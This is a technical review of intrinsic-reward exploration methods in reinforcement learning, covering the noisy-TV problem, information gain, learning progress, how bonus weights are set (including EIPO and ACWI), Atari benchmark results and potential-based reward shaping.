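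The study also compared several encoders. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, but a network with frozen random weights did almost as well as inverse-model features. The random features beat a random agent in 70% of the games, or 67% by the appendix's measure, and inverse-model features outperformed the random ones in only 55%. Freezing the encoder helps by keeping the forward model's target fixed during training. Atari screens may also be simple enough for random features to preserve what matters. The learned features transferred better when Mario moved from a daytime level to one at night. However, Burda and colleagues note that an encoder that learns by guessing actions may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, such as the other driver's car, which Pathak and colleagues wanted the summary to include.

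Two smaller experiments restored the task reward. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal, the PPO algorithm never found the goal by itself, but with a curiosity bonus it usually learned to reach it every time. The bonus also raised the average score in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards, though Burda and colleagues saw no large difference in these games and had not tuned the weight of the bonus.

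### Why error on pure noise never falls

The noisy-TV problem is the attraction of a curious agent to randomness that it can never learn to predict. A fair coin is the simplest example. Suppose a panel shows 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the model predicts some number p between them. Half the time the squared error is (1 − p)² and half the time it is p², so on average it is

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = (p − ½)² + ¼

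Learning can remove the first term by bringing p to ½. The second term does not depend on p, so the agent still earns ¼ per toss after a million tosses.

By contrast, the total error is limited for a door whose behaviour the model can learn. If the error is 1 on the first visit and halves on each later one, the total can never exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, which the coin passes on the ninth toss.

Many methods measure error by surprisal, −log p, where p is now the probability that the model gave to what happened. With a perfect model of the coin, the bonus is one bit per toss. More generally, as Burda and colleagues explain, a perfect model's average bonus equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of how unpredictable it is. An agent with a perfect model would therefore seek out the most random events. The same problem can arise in a world without randomness if the model is too small, learns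 poorly or lacks relevant information.

Burda and colleagues had not noticed this effect in their games, so they tried to produce it in the nine-room maze. They added a television and gave the agent an extra action that switched the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-model features, although in some runs the agent eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

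ICM's defence works against noise that the agent cannot influence, such as the white noise in the VizDoom test, where ICM did well. That noise was unrelated to the agent's actions, so the inverse model could ignore it. In the maze, the picture changed because the agent had pressed a button, so encoding the change helps the inverse model identify which action the agent took. The defence can therefore fail against noise that the agent can switch on.

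### Disagreement between models

One remedy is to train several forward models, f₁ to f_K, on the same experience from different starting weights, and to reward the variance of their predictions instead of their error:

r_intrinsic = Var_i[f_i(s,a)]

For the coin, three models might predict 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 after a few tosses, which gives a variance of about 0.027. After many tosses they might predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, which gives a variance of about 0.00007. Each model still has an average error of ¼, but their predictions nearly match, so the bonus is almost zero. In an unfamiliar part of the maze, the models have no shared data to bring their predictions together, so the bonus there is high.

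A drawback is that the agent has to train and run several models. The models may also agree for the wrong reason. Furutanpey and Dustdar found that their networks' disagreement shrank to almost nothing. They attribute this to the networks having learned from shared targets, which made them agree regardless of how much the agent had left to learn.

### Information gain

A more direct approach is to reward the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the world, or in practice for the weights of the model. Before an observation the agent assigns probabilities p(θ) to the possibilities, and afterwards it assigns the revised probabilities p(θ | D), where D is the new data. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

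r_intrinsic = Σ p(θ | D)·log₂[p(θ | D)/p(θ)]

The divergence is zero if the observation leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, and it grows as they change more. Furutanpey and Dustdar use an equivalent form for the gain an agent can expect from an action, which is the total surprise the agent expects minus the surprise that would remain even if it knew θ.

Two coins illustrate the subtraction. The agent knows that the first coin is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, and the agent considers these equally likely. The first toss of either coin has an expected surprise of one bit. Knowing θ would not reduce that surprise for the fair coin, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that knew θ for the trick coin would never be surprised, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. After one toss, the agent knows which trick coin it has, and the gain from further tosses is zero.

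VIME (variational information maximizing exploration), which Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, applies this idea to neural networks. Computing the revised beliefs exactly is infeasible for a network with many weights, so VIME uses a Bayesian neural network, which keeps an approximate probability distribution over its weights. Hou and colleagues acknowledge the strong theory behind such methods but consider them computationally demanding and hard to scale to visual domains such as Atari.

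### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's revised proposal of 1991 rewarded improvement in the model's predictions. On the fair coin, the error is ¼ both before and after training, so the improvement is zero. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure this improvement, also called learning progress, so they rewarded prediction error instead.

Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), measures it with two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and LPM records the logarithm of its mean squared error, ε. The agent updates this model at regular intervals. An error model, g, learns from a queue of recent errors to estimate how large the previous version's error would have been for a given observation o and action a. The bonus is the difference:

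r_intrinsic = g(o,a) − ε_current

If the expected error was 0.4 and the current error is 0.1, the bonus is ln(0.4) − ln(0.1) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Because of the logarithm, the bonus depends only on the ratio of the two errors, so a fall from 0.004 to 0.001 earns the same amount.

Hou and colleagues average over past errors instead of keeping the old model and comparing its error with the new one's. They argue that a single comparison can be negative even when the agent has learned something, and that averaging avoids this. They also prove that if the likelihood of the data depends on θ only through the mean squared error, the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Under a further condition, the bonus is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They describe the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain, but these results do not guarantee that an event with more information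 gain receives a larger bonus.

Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. In one transition a picture of a zero led to the same picture, and in the other a picture of a one led to a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. AMA, a method that subtracts an estimate of the randomness from the prediction error, needed about 400 steps and favoured the random transition until then. EDT, which rewards distance from the states already seen in the episode, kept favouring the random transition.

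Each method ran ten times under three conditions in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. Without noise, EDT visited the most places, averaging 1,276, compared with about 1,269 for LPM, a figure inferred from LPM's reported overall average. LPM led with 1,434 places when one wall displayed random pixels, and with 1,340 when the agent saw a random photograph instead of its normal view whenever it chose to stand still.

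A third test used MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 regions of the state space that each method visited, averaged over five runs. EME rewards the distance between successive states.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
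|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last row supports the explanation of why ICM-style features failed with the television, since they were among the best without noise and the worst with noise that the agent could trigger. LPM's exploration fell the least when noise was added, but four other methods explored more than LPM without noise. LPM's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs, which was almost 15 percentage points.

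When noise was added to the Atari game Space Invaders, LPM's score fell by 3.9%, while the score of EME, the best method there without noise, fell to zero. LPM also earned points in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 40 to 50 million in the same experiments. These runs were far shorter than those that set RND's published record, so they are evidence that LPM starts scoring sooner, but not that it reaches a higher final score.

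### The alarm and the display

It is hard to tell from training experiments whether a reward was badly chosen or was good but the agent failed to maximise it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) therefore asked what an agent would do if it maximised each bonus perfectly.

Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off its display. If it plays, the display stays on and, after each button press, shows a digit that the agent controls and a colour chosen by a fair coin toss. The agent knows these rules in advance, so it can learn nothing from the display. It can hear the alarm in either mode.

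Viteri and colleagues judge a policy by whether the evidence it gathers could replace the evidence that other policies would have gathered. An agent that inspected can generate the display's output by following the known rule and tossing a coin for the colour. But an agent that played cannot generate the answer that inspection would have given, because the alarm may still ring after a million silent steps. In the worst case the agent can only guess, and is wrong half the time. The evidence from inspection can therefore replace the evidence from play, but not the reverse, so inspection strictly dominates play.

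Several well-known bonuses nevertheless favour the display:

- **Counts.** Viteri and colleagues used the pseudo-count bonus with four possible observations, numbered 0 to 3. After inspection, the agent sees almost nothing but 0, and the bonus for a repeated observation shrinks. The display keeps producing different ones. Over 1,000 steps after startup with a silent alarm, the bonuses add up to about 62 for an agent that inspected and about 104 for one that plays and always chooses the higher digit. For any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection.
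- **Prediction error.** The startup observation carries two bits of surprise in either mode. After that, the random colour adds another bit each time the display updates, even though the agent's forecasts are as good as they can be.
- **Empowerment.** Klyubin and colleagues introduced this measure of an agent's influence in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the observation that follows, max I(A₁…A_n; O), where mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The agent can choose the digit on a working display, which gives one bit of influence. A display that is off gives none. Maximising empowerment thus preserves the agent's control over the digit at the expense of learning about the alarm.

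Rewards based on changes in belief do better. Viteri and colleagues tested information gain and the Brier reward, which is the sum of squared changes in the probabilities that the agent assigns to possible worlds. Both favour inspection over any finite horizon and whenever later rewards are discounted. The Hellinger and absolute rewards, which also measure belief change, favour inspection too but fail a second test.

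In that test the world has four hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One option reveals all four at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. The absolute reward sums the absolute changes in probability. Revealing all four bits at once gives a reward of 1.875, whereas revealing each single bit gives 1, for a total of 3. The agent therefore prefers the option that reveals less, because the reward is larger when it learns in more stages. Information gain and the Brier reward both favour revealing all four bits, by 4 bits to 3 and about 0.94 to 0.44 respectively.

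Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain and the Brier reward always give a higher total to a policy that strictly dominates another if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, the agent starts by giving every world some probability, and later rewards count in full. The alarm example has infinitely many possible worlds because the alarm could ring after any delay. If later rewards count in full, inspection and play then tie at two bits of information each. An agent that plays forever would hear any alarm that ever rings, and its average uncertainty shrinks to zero as it waits, although no finite wait settles the question in every possible world.

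They also constructed a score that rewards every strict improvement even with infinitely many worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. In a study of 22 small sets of worlds, planning with a finite version of the score gathered better evidence than planning with the Brier reward in 18 sets and worse in two. In an earlier benchmark, their approach never beat Brier, and they do not claim that it is better in general.

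All these results concern optimal policies, not training runs. An agent in training may try both inspection and play many times, so it may have recorded the answer about the alarm even if its final policy never inspects. A bonus whose optimal policy is good may still be hard to learn from, or hard to compute with a large neural network. An imperfect agent can also do better than the optimal policy for its bonus would suggest. In the maze with the television, for example, some runs learned to reach the goal anyway.

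## When the bonus outweighs the task, and how its weight is set

An agent that learns from r_task + β·r_intrinsic learns to maximise the sum, and the policy with the highest sum is not always the one that does the task best. Suppose the agent is ten steps from a goal that pays a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Beside the agent is a loop that pays a bonus of 0.05 on every step, forever, and the path to the goal pays no bonus. With γ = 0.99, walking to the goal is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Staying in the loop is worth

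β·0.05·(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = β·0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5β

The loop is therefore worth more than walking straight to the goal once β exceeds about 0.18. Above that value, the policy that maximizes the sum of task reward and bonus never collects the task reward, and better training only makes the agent more likely to find that policy. The value of looping for a while and then walking to the goal is a weighted average of 5β and 0.90, so either looping forever or walking straight to the goal is always at least as good.

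A bonus that fades has a milder effect. Suppose the loop gives a bonus of 0.05/√n on the agent's nth step there, as a count bonus would. Each extra step in the loop delays the goal by one step, which lowers the value of the task reward by 1% of 0.90, or about 0.009. With β = 1, the bonus exceeds this loss for 30 steps and then drops below it, so the agent leaves. If the count covers the agent's whole lifetime, the agent walks straight to the goal in every later episode. If the count restarts in each episode, the agent spends 30 steps in the loop every time, which reduces the value of the task reward from 0.90 to 0.67. These figures assume perfect planning. An agent that uses a neural network also has to unlearn its old estimate of the loop's value, which can make the delay much longer.

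### Loops in practice

Burda and colleagues saw a permanent loop of this kind in Montezuma's Revenge. As a comparison for RND, they trained an agent whose curiosity bonus was its error in predicting features of the next screen. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action, so near the boundary the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across. The error there never disappeared, which is a form of the noisy-TV problem. The agent's final average was 400 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a bonus.

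Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small world to produce the same conflict. The agent receives a task reward of 1 for every step it spends at a spot at the top of the map. A corridor at the bottom contains red dots that move to random places in each episode, so RND keeps giving the agent a bonus for visiting them. Over five runs, the agent with the RND bonus did worse on average than one that learned from the task reward alone.

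Even a bonus with a small weight can determine what the agent does when no task reward is within reach. Burda and colleagues noticed that RND agents often began to behave dangerously once they had collected every task reward they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Dangerous situations may have kept their bonus because they are hard to get into, so the agents had seen them less often than safe ones. By then the agents expected little more task reward, so they would lose little of it by dying early.

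### Evidence from the full set of Atari games

Bonuses look good on Montezuma's Revenge because an agent without one scores so little there. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested four bonuses on 60 Atari games, using the Rainbow learning algorithm throughout. The bonuses were RND, ICM and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and PixelCNN. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action it currently rates best. Here ε fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames.

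The table gives average scores after 200 million frames for eight of the games.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 11,595 |
| Up'n Down | 38,976 | 22,559 | 14,959 | 24,751 |
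| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 15,470 |
| Yars' Revenge | 44,143 | 56,794 | 43,173 | 45,821 |
| Enduro | 2,153 | 2,176 | 2,185 | 32 |

Every bonus beat ε-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge, and RND did little better than the CTS pseudo-counts of 2016. The bonuses made no visible difference overall on the other six games classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards, and they clearly hurt performance on Gravitar. Taïga and colleagues found that gains on some games roughly cancelled losses on others across the whole set. Methods that did well on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse elsewhere.

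ICM's result on Enduro, a racing game, is the most extreme. The agent learned to play and then lost the skill, although the task reward was available throughout. It averaged 1,683 points after 50 million frames, 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million, while the ε-greedy agent stayed near 2,150.

The results may be poor because researchers usually tune the weight on Montezuma's Revenge, where heavy exploration helps. Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned the CTS bonus and RND on five other games. The best weight for CTS fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, and the best weight for RND stayed at 0.00005. Scores rose on the tuning games, but neither bonus did better on other easy games. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

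Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. Rainbow stores past experience and replays important transitions more often, so it can learn from a rare event without revisiting it. Taïga and colleagues left out the other changes that Burda and colleagues had combined with RND, including separate value estimates. Their study is therefore strong evidence against simply adding a bonus to a good algorithm, but weaker evidence against the full RND method.

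### Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO on 61 games. Without a bonus, PPO averaged 0.2 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 13,416 on James Bond, a game that is easy to explore. Adding the RND bonus raised the average on Montezuma's Revenge to 2,280 but lowered it on James Bond by 70%, to 3,972.

The agent's poor result in James Bond may have come from how PPO learned from two rewards on different scales, rather than from the policy that maximises their sum. Chen and colleagues tried several weights and found that the task reward and the bonus were of similar size at a weight of about 23. The agent that did badly used a weight of 1, and raising it to 23 improved the score substantially, which does not fit the explanation that the bonus was too large. Rescaling the task reward also removed the loss, bringing the average to 13,474.

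The loss also depends on the learning algorithm. Taïga and colleagues measured 722 points on James Bond with Rainbow alone and 840 when they added RND. In Yars' Revenge, RND raised the score with Rainbow and lowered it with PPO, and in Chopper Command it did the opposite. A designer therefore cannot tell from the game alone whether a bonus will help.

In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), exploration bonuses had already lowered the score in Q*bert. The predictive model adapted too slowly to a dramatic change in the game, so nearly every state earned about the same bonus.

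### Putting the rewards on a common scale

The numerical size of a bonus depends partly on arbitrary design choices. In RND, doubling the outputs of both networks makes the squared error four times as large, although no state has become any newer. Taïga and colleagues chose weights ranging from 0.00005 for RND to 0.1 for PixelCNN pseudo-counts, a factor of 2,000.

Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return. A given β then has roughly the same effect in different games and at different times, but the designer still has to choose β. Normalisation can also slow the fading of a novelty bonus. If every bonus halves and the estimated standard deviation later halves, the normalised bonus returns to its old size. How much this matters depends on how quickly old rewards lose their influence on the running estimate.

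The designer can also normalise the task reward, as Chen and colleagues did in James Bond. They found that this improved RND overall, especially in games where the bonus had harmed performance. In Time Pilot, the average score rose from 9,181 to 21,409, compared with 19,545 for the agent without a bonus. But in Gopher, it fell from 13,036 to 2,860.

### Separate value estimates

A learning algorithm such as PPO uses a value estimate, a prediction of the return from a given state, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Because a return is a sum, the agent can learn one estimate for the task return and another for the intrinsic return, and add them:

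V(s) = V_task(s) + V_intrinsic(s)

If both parts use the same discount factor and stop at the same point, their sum predicts the same quantity as a single estimate, so the best policy does not change. Splitting the estimate lets the designer treat the two rewards differently, as RND does at "game over".

The task reward and the bonus can also have different discount factors. A task reward of 1 that is 200 steps away is worth 0.13 with γ = 0.99 and 0.82 with γ = 0.999. Burda and colleagues found that raising the task reward's discount factor to 0.999 greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but that raising the bonus's factor to 0.999 as well made them worse.

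They had also expected separate estimates to help by themselves, because the task reward follows a fixed rule while the bonus keeps changing. But when both returns stopped at the end of the game, a single estimate did slightly better. A second estimate also gives the network something extra to learn, which can change its performance for reasons unrelated to exploration. *When should agents explore?* (2021) therefore warns against directly comparing agents with and without an RND estimate.

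### Decay schedules

A designer can also reduce the weight during training. A linear schedule sets

β(i) = β_start − (i/I)·(β_start − β_end)

where i is the current training iteration and I is the one at which the decay stops. If β_end is zero, the agent finishes by learning from the task reward alone, and a permanent loop loses its value.

Choosing I in advance is difficult. In the example with the loop, a weight that falls from 1 to 0 drops below 0.18 only after 82% of the schedule, and until then the loop remains the better plan. A faster schedule might remove the bonus before the agent has ever reached the goal.

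Chen and colleagues tested a linear schedule on RND with a normalised task reward. It nearly doubled the average score in Star Gunner, from 16,885 to 32,326, but lowered the average in Battle Zone from 72,117 to 61,939, even further below the 83,826 the agent reached without a bonus. Some games may also need more exploration late in training. In Carnival, Chen and colleagues' proposed method raised the relative weight of the bonus near the end, and the score jumped.

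### Choosing among policies with different weights

Never Give Up, which combines episodic and lifetime novelty, trains a family of policies with different bonus weights and discount factors, so that some explore heavily and others concentrate on the task. Its successor, Agent57, adds a controller that chooses which policy to use for the next episode. The controller uses a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the result of each pick, in this case the episode's task return.

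The controller compares policies by task reward, without the bonus, so it does not favour a policy that scores well only on novelty. If heavy exploration stops increasing the task reward, the controller can shift to a policy with a small bonus weight, and it can shift back later. Agent57 was the first agent to exceed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a widely used Atari set. That result also reflects other improvements and a very large amount of training, so it does not isolate the effect of the controller.

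Like any learner with sparse rewards, the controller has nothing to learn from until some policy finds a task reward. Every episode before then returns zero, whatever the weight. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) points out that the controller also chooses one weight for a whole policy. An agent that has explored one part of the world thoroughly and another hardly at all might need a different weight in each.

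### Learning a weight for each state

Nguyen and Nguyen's method, ACWI, trains a small network to produce a weight β(s) for each state. The agent learns from

r = r_task + c·β(s)·r_intrinsic

where c is a fixed constant, 0.001 in the experiments, and β(s) can range from 0.1 to 2. The intrinsic reward is ICM's prediction error after two adjustments. Nguyen and Nguyen subtract the average error of the current batch of experience and divide by its standard deviation, and they then set all negative values to zero.

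The weight network learns to maximise the correlation, within a batch, between a step's weighted bonus and the discounted task return that follows. For example, it raises the weight near a locked door if surprising events there tend to come before success, and lowers it in a side room where they don't. A penalty keeps the weights from moving far from 1 without good evidence.

Nguyen and Nguyen compared ACWI with PPO alone and with five fixed weights from 0.1 to 2 on five MiniGrid tasks, running each method five times. They report that ACWI learned faster early in training and varied less between runs on four tasks, including an 8-by-8 DoorKey. In DoorKey and in a task where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, most of the learned weights ended near the minimum of 0.1, so the bonus counted for less once the agent had learned the task.

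ACWI had no clear advantage on the fifth task, a large empty room with a goal square. Almost every attempt there returned zero at first. When all returns in a batch are zero, no choice of weights changes the correlation, so the network learns nothing and β(s) stays near 1. The method can therefore refine exploration only after the agent's first successes.

The evidence is also limited because Nguyen and Nguyen use small tasks and present learning curves without a table of final scores. They do not make clear whether they also multiplied the fixed-weight agents' bonus by 0.001. If they did not, ACWI's bonus was far smaller, and that alone could explain some of the difference. ACWI also does not guarantee good task performance, because a bonus can correlate with success and still draw the agent into detours.

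### EIPO: a constraint on the task return

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), the method that Chen and colleagues propose, starts from a condition on the result. Let J_task(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and let J_sum(π) be its expected return with the bonus included. EIPO looks for a policy π_mix that solves

maximise J_sum(π_mix), subject to J_task(π_mix) = max J_task(π)

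The maximum on the right is the best task return that any policy can achieve, so the bonus can influence only the choice among policies that achieve it. In the earlier example, the loop earns a task return of 0 and the best policy earns 0.90, so the constraint excludes the loop whatever the value of β. The constraint applies to the task reward as the designer wrote it, including any loopholes.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance. EIPO therefore trains a second policy, π_task, to maximise the task return alone, and uses it as a stand-in for the best one. It also replaces the strict constraint with a penalty, so that π_mix now maximises

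J_sum(π_mix) + α·[J_task(π_mix) − J_task(π_task)]

The multiplier α sets how strongly falling short is penalized. Since J_sum already includes the task return once, π_mix in effect learns from (1 + α)·r_task + β·r_intrinsic, so the bonus has a weight of β/(1 + α) relative to the task reward. If β = 1 in the example, the loop stops being the best policy when α exceeds about 4.5.

EIPO adjusts α during training, with a small step size η:

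α ← α − η·[J_task(π_mix) − J_task(π_task)]

If π_mix earns less task reward than π_task, the bracket is negative, so α rises and the bonus counts for less. If π_mix earns more, exploration is helping, so α falls and the bonus counts for more.

The two policies share most of their neural network, and training alternates between them:

1. **Improving π_mix.** The agent plays with π_task. EIPO scores each action by r_task + β·r_intrinsic + α·A(s,a), where A(s,a) = r_task + γV(s′) − V(s) and V is the task return that π_task expects. In the loop, V is about 0.90, so staying for one more step gives A = −0.009, which is the cost of the delay. EIPO then changes π_mix to favour actions with high scores.
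2. **Improving π_task.** The agent plays with π_mix, and π_task learns from that experience how to earn more task reward. If the bonus has led π_mix to a key, π_task can learn to fetch it without needing the bonus.

In each stage, EIPO also gives the policy that is playing an ordinary update towards its own goal, so that changes to the shared layers do not damage it. EIPO switches stages when its objective stops improving, because Chen and colleagues found that switching at every iteration hurt performance. It updates α each time it finishes improving π_mix.

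In the small world with the red dots, EIPO scored higher than RND. It also scored slightly higher than the agent without a bonus, possibly because that agent never found the goal in some runs. The multiplier fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, levelled off while the agent was finding the task reward, and rose after about a million steps.

### Results on 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues trained each method at least five times per game, for about 49 million frames in most games and 98 million in Montezuma's Revenge. EIPO used the RND bonus and began with α = 0.5 in every game. Their main measure is the probability that a run of one method beats a run of another on the same game, averaged over all games, with ties counting as half.

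RND beat PPO without a bonus with a probability of 0.49, no better than chance. EIPO beat PPO without a bonus with a probability of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), and beat the decay schedule with a probability of 0.59. The table gives average scores for nine games. The last three columns all use a normalised task reward.

| Game | No bonus | RND | RND, normalised | RND, decaying | EIPO |
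|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Yars' Revenge | 92,556 | 73,411 | 85,852 | 77,850 | 149,710 |
| Battle Zone | 83,826 | 47,128 | 72,117 | 61,939 | 87,478 |
| Asterix | 14,313 | 14,113 | 16,873 | 20,078 | 12,472 |
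| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 140,334 | 137,036 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

In James Bond and Montezuma's Revenge, most of the improvement comes from normalising the task reward. EIPO's contribution is clearer in Star Gunner and Yars' Revenge, where it scores far above every other method in the table.

Chen and colleagues also compared EIPO with an earlier method that keeps the two policies similar but does not impose the constraint. That method did no better than RND with a normalised task reward when each was compared with PPO, which suggests that the constraint matters. In a further test, they tried five bonus weights for RND on each of six games. No single weight worked consistently, and they report that EIPO outperformed RND even when they tuned the weight for each game.

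A method could win most comparisons by suppressing the bonus in easy games, even if it failed in hard ones. To check whether EIPO did this, Chen and colleagues looked at the 30 games in which RND had beaten PPO without a bonus, and rescaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and PPO without a bonus gets 1. The median was 1.22 for RND and 1.13 for EIPO, so EIPO kept part of the benefit in a typical game. EIPO had the higher mean, 436 to RND's 385, but the confidence intervals were very wide. Montezuma's Revenge also inflates both means, because PPO without a bonus scored almost zero there. Choosing games that RND had won also favours RND.

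### What EIPO does not guarantee

In Chen and colleagues' results, EIPO's average score was lower than that of PPO without a bonus in at least a dozen games, including Asterix, Crazy Climber and Gopher, although they write that EIPO matched or outperformed it in every game. Most of these gaps are small, and some may be due to chance, but the constraint as stated would allow none of them.

In practice, the algorithm only approximates that constraint. It compares a policy's task return with that of the current π_task, which may itself be a poor policy. If π_task has never found the goal, its task return is zero, and a policy that stays in the loop forever does no worse. The constraint then has no effect until one of the two policies finds a task reward.

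EIPO also estimates one policy's return from experience collected with the other, which is reliable only while the two behave similarly. The derivation assumes that they are identical at the start of each stage that improves π_mix, but the algorithm does not ensure this. Chen and colleagues leave relaxing the assumption to future work. They also drop α from one of the value estimates because the network had trouble learning a target that kept changing. Potential-based shaping avoids the need for such estimates by restricting the form of the added reward.

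β/(1 + α) never reaches zero for finite α, so EIPO can reduce a harmful bonus but cannot remove it. Chen and colleagues saw this when they replaced RND with ICM and kept the same settings for α. In Kaboom!, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, so ICM gave a high bonus for dying, and EIPO recovered only part of the lost performance. In Enduro, where ICM had also ruined the Rainbow agent, EIPO still performed poorly.

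## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a reward for moving towards the goal, which led the agent to ride in small circles. It was rewarded for the part of each circle that approached the goal and not penalized for the rest. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), the agent could collect unlimited reward this way without ever reaching the goal.

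Suppose the circle has three points, A, B and C, with A farthest from the goal and C nearest, and the agent earns 1 for every move that brings it closer. The moves from A to B and from B to C each earn 1, and the move from C back to A earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, circling forever earns a discounted total of about 67, so a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal is too small to make the agent stop circling.

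The profit disappears if the agent also pays for moving away. The designer gives each point a score, called its potential, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Each move then earns the new potential, discounted by one step, minus the old one. Going from A to B earns 0.99·1 − 0 = 0.99, going from B to C earns 0.99·2 − 1 = 0.98, and going from C to A earns 0.99·0 − 2 = −2. At the start of the lap, these three rewards are worth

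0.99 + 0.99·0.98 − 0.99²·2 = 0

### The theorem and its proof

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this works for every potential and every task of a certain kind. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The policies that maximise the task reward plus F are exactly the policies that maximise the task reward alone. The theorem covers tasks that never end and tasks that end in one fixed final state.

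The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After N steps, only γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the task never ends and Φ has an upper and a lower limit, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. The whole stream of shaping rewards is then worth −Φ(s₀), whichever path the agent takes. If Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, the shaped version is

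Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The agent is already in state s when it chooses, so Φ(s) lowers the value of every action by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

By the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the task reward as the designer wrote it, even if the designer made a mistake. If a programmer accidentally rewards the agent every time a door opens, the best policy is to open and close the door forever, with or without shaping. Forbes and colleagues therefore limit their work to tasks whose reward is precisely known.

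### Faster learning with the same optimum

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the best achievable return from each state, V*(s), as its potential when the designer knows it. For the agent in the earlier example, ten steps from a goal worth 1, this potential is about 0.90. A step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of 0, standing still earns −0.009, and a step back earns −0.018. The agent can therefore recognise the best move from the next reward alone, without first reaching the goal and working out which moves helped. A designer who knew V* exactly would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can also guide the agent towards the goal.

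Wiewiora showed in 2003 that such shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values. Consider an agent that stores a value Q(s,a) for every state and action in a table. After each step, it changes that value in proportion to

r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

If a second agent gets no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every value, this expression gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping reward. The two agents therefore make the same changes to their values after every step. If they choose actions by comparing the values within a state, they also behave identically. Shaping thus has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting values, and experience eventually replaces the starting values in both agents.

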